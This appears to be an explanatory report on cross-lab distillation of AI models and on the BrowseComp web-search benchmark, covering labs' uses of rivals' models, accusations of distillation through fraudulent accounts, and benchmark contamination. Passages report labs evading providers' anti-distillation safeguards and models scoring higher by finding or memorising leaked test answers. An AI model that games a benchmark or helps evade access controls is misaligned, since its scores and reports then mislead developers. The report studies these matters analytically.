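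Full probabilities are easiest to use when the teacher and student have the same tokenizer. If the teacher splits "salty" into two tokens and the student doesn't, the lab can't compare their probabilities directly. *ActionOPD* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the actions the models choose during a task instead of their tokens. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to teach two Qwen3 models, which have a different tokenizer.

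*ActionOPD* is an example of on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answer and the teacher model evaluates it, so the corrections address mistakes the student makes. A lab that has the teacher's weights can compute the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote, while a lab using an ordinary API can usually only ask the teacher for a grade or a better answer.

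### Muse Spark's open teachers

Meta developed Muse Spark over nine months under the codename Avocado. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that some of the training data came from other companies' open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google. A Meta spokesperson said that the company, like others in the industry, uses distillation "to learn from openly available AI models and improve our own" and applies strict safeguards.

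Reports differ on which OpenAI models Meta drew on. Gao and Chen, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, wrote in December 2025 that Meta had drawn on OpenAI's "proprietary systems". Meta's own wording suggests gpt-oss, which anyone can download, whereas OpenAI places restrictions on using its closed models to train competitors. Gao and Chen also noted that Meta was now learning from Alibaba's Qwen, after Alibaba had long tried to catch up with Meta's Llama.

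An American lab thus gained from a Chinese release, but nobody outside Meta knows how much. Bloomberg could not establish which Qwen model Meta had used, and Meta has not said whether it trained on the model's written answers or its full output probabilities. A Meta executive conceded that Muse Spark lagged behind rival products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and coding was a particular weakness.

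With Qwen's weights, Meta could generate as much text as it liked on its own chips, where Alibaba could not see its prompts. Without them, Meta could still have bought written answers from Alibaba, which also sells access to its models.

Meta initially shared little in return, keeping Muse Spark's weights and architecture private. But in August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models distilled from Muse Spark, and said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Alibaba can therefore download models that may contain some of what Muse Spark learned from Qwen.

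Thinking Machines, another American lab, used a Chinese model in a similar way. It pretrained its model Inkling independently, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company accused three Chinese labs of getting access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total.

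| Lab | Exchanges | What the requests focused on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents that reason and use tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from technical records of the requests, and in some cases from what other companies had seen on their platforms. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours.

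Outsiders can't check these attributions, and Anthropic has a stake in them as a competitor and a supporter of chip export controls. But its counts are specific enough for a rough comparison. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts the usual size of a fine-tuning dataset at around a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a small part of one dataset, while Moonshot and MiniMax each had enough for several.

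That comparison probably overstates the amount of coding data, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. If the average was 50, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain only 260,000 complete tasks. Anthropic's numbers also don't show how many answers a lab kept, or how much those answers improved its models.

The later counts are much higher. In a letter to senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026 to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, its counts for May to July were over 151 million for Alibaba and over 23 million for Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

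### The accusation about Fable

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July he wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, and that it had built an internal platform for doing this while avoiding detection.

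Researchers told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, that no public evidence accompanied the statement. China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as lacking "any actual evidence", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

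The dates also make the strongest form of the claim hard to accept. Fable became publicly available on 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot might have had time for a small, late round of fine-tuning, but that could not have produced most of K3's ability. This objection would not hold if Moonshot had earlier access to Fable, but the White House has not publicly shown that it did.

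Moonshot had much more time to learn from older models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and accused Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi models, starting in mid-2025 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). That would have been a year before K3. China's commerce ministry called these allegations groundless too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

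Anthropic has since mentioned one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. The introduction to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August, does not name the lab responsible. It shows that someone tried to distil a model of this class, but does not connect the attempt to K3.

### How much a student can learn

The agencies' advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

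A student's own ability limits how much it can gain from a teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to small models and measured how often one attempt at a problem succeeded. Every student improved, but on every benchmark, a student's single attempt after training still did worse than the best of many attempts before training. The range of problems a student could solve at all barely changed, and in two comparisons it lost more problems than it gained (11 lost and 3 gained in one, 22 lost and 9 gained in the other).

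Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Training on the teacher's written answers is less restricted because they include solutions the student would never have written. DeepSeek's experiments with Qwen2.5-32B are an example, although that model was already a capable base model.

Students also tend to score lower than their teachers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested this with teachers of 8 billion weights and students of fewer than 1 billion. The reasoning teacher scored 88.6 on a checklist for summaries, while its student scored 75.1. At assigning labels, that teacher and a non-reasoning one both scored about 68, and their students scored between 55 and 58. A student of a larger teacher scored 66.3 on the labels but only 71.0 on the summaries, so the best teacher depended on the task.

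A stronger teacher usually helps. In *ActionOPD*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed better than Qwen3.7-Flash and produced better students, and the student with 8 billion weights outperformed the one with 4 billion. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefit of a much better teacher generally outweighed the problem of it being too advanced for its student. On a few tasks, though, some students did worse than before distillation.

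The gap between teacher and student can be too large when the student is very small. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the direction in which different teachers would push a student's weights with the direction that would improve its answers. A student with 0.6 billion weights got the most useful push from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution. On one of the tests, a student with 1.7 billion weights could make better use of an outside teacher with 8 billion.

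These students are thousands of times smaller than K3, so their difficulty in following a large teacher is weak evidence about Moonshot. Moonshot did still need a strong base model, and had to design and pretrain a network with 2.8 trillion weights before answers from Claude could help much. Answers don't reveal a teacher's architecture, so K3's new attention layers and its system of experts must have come from elsewhere.

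Lambert thinks distillation mainly helps early in post-training, especially when a lab starts on a subject where it is far behind, such as advanced physics. The lab gathers questions, collects a frontier model's answers and fine-tunes on them. It then has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning, which contributes more to final performance than it used to. Anthropic's report that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers doesn't change Lambert's view, because the number of exchanges was very small for reinforcement learning.

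Lambert also argued in a podcast that if training on a model's answers were enough, everyone could catch up with open models such as K3 or Z.AI's GLM, whose answers anyone can collect. Other labs had not caught up with GLM in this way. K3 had come out only days earlier, so it was too early to tell whether the same would be true of it.

Test scores alone can't establish how much of K3's ability came from a teacher model. The Information reported that K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of Fable and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that a joint British and American evaluation found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cybersecurity.

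*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher on one measure and still lack abilities that the measure doesn't cover. K3's uneven results would fit that pattern, but they could also be explained by its lab putting more effort into coding than into cybersecurity.

### When access became harder

In 2026 the American labs made their models harder to distil, which gives some indication of how much Chinese labs had depended on them. In October Anthropic reported that, in early results, its new safeguards had cut the data and reasoning distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes.

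The following month, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, said that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. New American restrictions on computing power could push the release into 2027.

If the source is right, distillation significantly affected Z.AI's schedule. But losing a teacher evidently did not stop the company's other work. That month it released GLM-5.4, using an existing model with 750 billion weights, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights.

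The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese companies turned to Google's models as teachers after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls. One provider's safeguards therefore protect it less if a competitor's model is a good enough teacher.

### Terms of use and the American position

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission, according to AsiaOne. These terms are contracts with customers, and distillation itself is not illegal. Fudan University notes that no clear precedent settles whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes its intellectual property.

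Researchers have long trained models on the outputs of closed models, and have often said so publicly. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were both trained on text produced with OpenAI's GPT models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

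Open-weight licences are usually more generous. Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3 and gpt-oss, does not restrict training on a model's outputs. Some other licences do, including Meta's licence for Llama 2, which barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1. A lab that runs its own copy can break such a rule without the developer noticing, but a large company like Meta would be taking a legal risk.

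Because the terms differ, the American lab Thinking Machines could lawfully train Inkling on Kimi K2.5's answers but not on Claude's. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, Inkling may have learned something from Claude indirectly. The investment firm Sequoia Capital complains that American labs have no direct lawful way to learn from American frontier models.

The US government has tried to distinguish open models from covert distillation. Axios reports that Kratsios defended open-weight models and called legitimate distillation vital for making smaller, more efficient models. He objected to large-scale covert distillation aimed at stealing proprietary technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could respond with sanctions or by adding companies to the list of those that need a licence to receive American technology.

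On that view, how a lab got the answers matters most. Meta used models that their developers had offered to everyone, whereas the government accuses Moonshot of deceiving a provider that had refused it access. The training step could be identical in both cases. Chinese officials accepted part of this distinction in talks in July, when they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

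### Whether closing the weights helps

If Anthropic's counts are roughly right, rivals collected well over 100 million exchanges with Claude without having its weights. A lab may therefore gain little by keeping its weights private while it sells answers to the public. A rival needs only those answers for the first stage of fine-tuning, where Lambert thinks distillation helps most.

The other reading is that open weights make a teacher model cheaper, remove the limits on its use and ensure that nobody can cut off access to it. Of these advantages, the lower cost matters least. DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million tokens of V4-Pro's output, so about $15,000 would buy as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Even ten times that amount would be a small expense for a large company.

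The limits matter more, especially for on-policy distillation, in which the teacher has to evaluate everything the student writes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training. Evaluating that many with a closed model would take more exchanges for one training run than Anthropic's February report attributed to Moonshot in total. The provider would probably notice, and it could not easily supply full probabilities without making its model much easier to copy. With an open teacher, the lab can evaluate every answer and compute the full probabilities on its own chips.

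Z.AI's delay shows why the risk of being cut off matters too. Meta could plan nine months of work around Qwen because Alibaba couldn't take back the files.

Labs keep their strongest models closed, so a rival that uses only open teachers has to accept weaker ones. This may be less of a disadvantage than one would expect. According to Lambert, researchers developing the leading fully open training recipes have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and have often got better results from smaller ones. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to learn from because a lab can modify and experiment with them.

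## BrowseComp: a published benchmark as a target for other labs

Training on a model's answers requires some access to the model, but a rival lab can use a published benchmark without that access. In April 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-search questions with short answers, along with its own models' scores but not their weights. Fifteen months later, Moonshot reported a higher score on it for its open-weight Kimi K3 than OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

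BrowseComp gave other labs a specific task and a score to beat. Its answers are easy to check, so a team can change its training, rerun the test and see whether the change helped. Labs used mathematics scores in much the same way to track progress in reasoning models.

A team can use the test as a guide only if its system gets some questions right. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) tested an open-source agent and two commercial ones, from Anthropic and Google, on 60 of the questions. All three scored zero, so the test could not rank them. After the researchers changed the open-source agent to split each question into parts and search repeatedly, it got six right.

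### How OpenAI built the questions

OpenAI's question writers started with the answer, a person, place or thing, and listed facts about it that together fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived TV series from the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father had spent over three decades in law enforcement.

Suppose there were 2,000 series in that decade, and the four clues fit 10%, 5%, 5% and 20% of them. Each clue alone leaves at least 100 candidates. If the clues are independent, the expected number of series that fit all four by chance is

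2,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1

so the answer is probably unique. Someone who already has the right title needs to check only four facts, but someone without it may have to look up hundreds of casts.

According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), BrowseComp's question writers confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions. They also checked that the answers did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches, and aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to solve.

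The finished Deep Research solved 51.5% of the BrowseComp problems. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with browsing, and o1 scored 9.9% without browsing. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, notes that OpenAI had trained Deep Research for this kind of task. Rivals that targeted the benchmark were therefore working on a skill that OpenAI had already chosen to develop.

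### From 12% to 91%

The first follow-up, *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), appeared within the month. It used OpenAI's method to write new questions about the Chinese web, because translated questions often turned into easy keyword searches. Ten expert contributors wrote 480 questions. They discarded 76 that a colleague could solve within ten minutes and 115 that had more than one valid answer, which left 289.

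OpenAI's Deep Research came first on the Chinese test too, with 42.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% without web search but only 7.6% with it, and a result like that gives a lab a specific problem to fix.

The table follows BrowseComp from there, using the labs' own reports for their models.

| Date | System or test | BrowseComp | How the lab used or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | first published scores |
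| April 2025 | BrowseComp-ZH | | 289 new Chinese questions |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's WebSailor-72B | 12.0% | up to 30 tool calls |
| September 2025 | Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4% | up to 128 tool calls, average of three runs |
| November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | up to 300 steps, old search results hidden when memory fills |
| February 2026 | StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash | 69.0% | up to 1,000 steps, history discarded at 72,000 tokens |
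| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 91.2% | history compacted at 300,000 tokens |

A tool call is one action, such as a search or a page visit. On the Chinese questions, WebSailor scored 30.1% and Tongyi DeepResearch scored 46.7%, so Alibaba passed OpenAI's original score on them within five months. In its launch post for K2 Thinking, Moonshot gives a human baseline of 29.2% for the English test.

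Part of the rise in the table comes from more generous test conditions. A long search produces more text than a model can take in at once, so some labs delete the history and have the model restart from the question, while others have it summarise what it has found. Some run many copies of the model in parallel and combine their answers. The same model can score very differently depending on these methods. The figures for Tongyi and Kimi K3 below are from their developers' reports, and the others are from Steel.dev.

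| Model | Score | Setting | Score | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4% | one agent | 58.3% | parallel agents, findings combined |
| Z.AI's GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | standard | 67.5% | managed history |
| Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 56.6% | one attempt | 73.1% | "heavy thinking" mode |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% | history folded | 78.6% | history discarded |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | one agent | 78.4% | swarm of agents |
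| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | full history kept | 91.2% | history compacted |

Tongyi DeepResearch used parallel agents to come within two points of K2 Thinking, a much larger model. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, Kimi K2.5's swarm can include up to 100 agents making 1,500 tool calls between them, so the swarm's score is a poor guide to how a single agent would do.

Sample size also limits how precisely scores can be compared. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports results on only 200 of the questions, because searches cost money. Its 30% score has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even on the full test, K3 leads GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4%, by about ten questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

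### Training questions modelled on the test

Unlike most labs that publish a BrowseComp score, Alibaba's WebSailor team discussed the benchmark's influence on its training. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) sorts search questions into three levels: those that need at most one simple search, those with a fixed chain of steps, and those with no obvious path to the answer. It places BrowseComp in the hardest level and argues that open-source agents scored near zero on it because their training questions came only from the two easier levels.

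A program then generated harder questions. It started from an obscure entry in the database Wikidata and followed links at random to build a network of related facts. It picked part of the network, wrote a question about it and blurred the details, so that an exact date might become "in the early 2010s".

Li and colleagues used BrowseComp to check the result. They counted how many tool calls each new question needed and found that the distribution "closely mirrors" BrowseComp's. In an older training set, over half the questions needed only two calls. They also tested OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 90% of the older training questions, 47% of the new ones and 26% of BrowseComp.

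This is direct evidence that the benchmark shaped the work. WebSailor scored 12.0%, up from 3.8% for the best earlier open agent in its comparison, though some of the gain may come from other changes to the training.

Alibaba used the same kind of questions for its next agent. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar random walk, followed by steps that increase the uncertainty in each question. Alibaba then used a version of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, to reward correct final answers. Short, checkable answers suit both this training and testing, so BrowseComp gave labs a template for training data as well as a target. But BrowseComp was only one of the eight benchmarks Alibaba used to test this agent.

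By 2026 researchers had automated most of OpenAI's procedure. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, describe a program that starts from a hidden answer t and collects main clues. If C_i is the set of things that fit clue i, the program requires that every C_i be large but that

C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ … ∩ C_n = {t}

meaning that only the answer fits all of them. It adds some distracting clues, then has an agent attempt the question. If the agent succeeds too quickly, the program rewrites the clues that made it easy. This is very close to what OpenAI's writers had done by hand.

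The evidence about Moonshot is weaker. Its launch posts for K2 Thinking and K3 report scores and settings but don't describe the training questions. Still, even a closed lab's description of how it ran a test can be useful to a competitor. According to the notes to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot took part of its test procedure, the method of compacting the history, from Anthropic's model cards for Claude.

### Could labs have written their own test?

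Other labs could have built a similar benchmark themselves, and BrowseComp-ZH suggests that it would not have been very hard. Ten people wrote and checked BrowseComp-ZH, and it appeared in the same month as BrowseComp. Other difficult tests for agents, such as GAIA, already existed. A large lab that wanted a private set of search questions could have paid for one.

BrowseComp came with OpenAI's scores, but a rival could have got scores for a private test by putting its own questions to OpenAI's paid product, as Zhou and colleagues did by hand. So BrowseComp probably saved a big lab a few weeks of work and gave it a result that outsiders would recognise. Small academic groups had more to gain, because they can't easily pay for annotators and thousands of searches.

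### Leaked questions

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. OpenAI included a canary, a distinctive marker that helps developers filter out pages containing the benchmark, but this only works if developers look for the marker and everyone who copies the questions copies it too.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives examples from other benchmarks. In one, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base answered a programming problem and then wrote out the next problem in the test, including the original's misspelling of "example". A base model could hardly do this without having seen the test.

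An agent can also find the answers while it searches. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that reveal only a benchmark's name, pages that give away helpful context, and pages that contain the answer. Moonshot measured the effect on Humanity's Last Exam, another public test. K2 Thinking scored 51.3% when it could visit Hugging Face, where people share datasets, and 44.9% when Moonshot blocked the site.

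Blocking known sites, as Pang and colleagues also do, makes it harder for a model to find answers on the web but can't remove anything it has memorised. Other researchers have therefore written new questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses three agents to generate questions from recent information, so its developers can keep replacing old ones.

### Searching or remembering

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how much of a high BrowseComp score comes from searching. M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly without search or other tools, given four attempts per question. This doesn't prove that MiniMax trained on the questions, because a model that knows a lot about the world can guess some of the answers.

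The total score can hide how much searching helps a model. With tools, M2.5 gained 28.5 points to reach 73.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points, rising from 20.4% to 69.8%.

The researchers then used BrowseComp-Plus, a version in which agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web. They removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% with no search tool. The agents had often guessed an answer from memory and searched to confirm it. When they found no confirmation, they tended to drop correct guesses.

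LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Every model scored below 2% from memory, and with search their scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about the same effort for both tests, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop.

This is good evidence that BrowseComp scores overstate how well agents search, but the scores are not meaningless. A small, 9-billion-weight agent from Pang and colleagues scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. The LiveBrowseComp score is still far higher than the agent could have got from memory, and it beats GPT-5.2's 28%. Li and colleagues found that WebSailor, trained only on difficult questions, did well on a sample of simple factual ones.

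Another complaint is that the task itself is too narrow. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) argues that tests like BrowseComp often fail to reflect what users want, which may be a long report on a question with no single right answer. OpenAI had anticipated this complaint and compared BrowseComp to programming contests, which measure only part of a programmer's work. A lab that trains mainly for such a test may still get an agent that is better at finding obscure names than at writing useful reports.

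### What a downloadable model adds

OpenAI set the target without releasing a model, by publishing the questions, the grading method and the score to beat. Within three months, Alibaba was building training data to match the benchmark. Alibaba started from its own open Qwen weights, but these would have been just as useful for any other target.

Weights are more useful for finding out why a system fails. The WebSailor team had to test some closed competitors by hand through their websites, and could not run all of them on every benchmark. With a downloaded model, a lab can repeat the test as often as it likes on a version that never changes, and read every step. For example, *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch on questions in several languages and found problems with the format of the model's tool calls.

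LiveBrowseComp traced whether each search query came from a web page or from the model's own reasoning. This was possible because the models it studied show their reasoning, which OpenAI's closed models mostly hide. A hosted service that showed its reasoning would have allowed the same tracing without releasing the weights. But checking a base model for leaked questions usually requires the weights, because few companies sell access to their base models.

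A rival that has a model's weights can't always reproduce its published score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 86.3% on BrowseComp with a swarm of agents, but Steel.dev notes that the swarm is part of Moonshot's hosted product. A rival that downloads the model would have to build a similar system to repeat the test.
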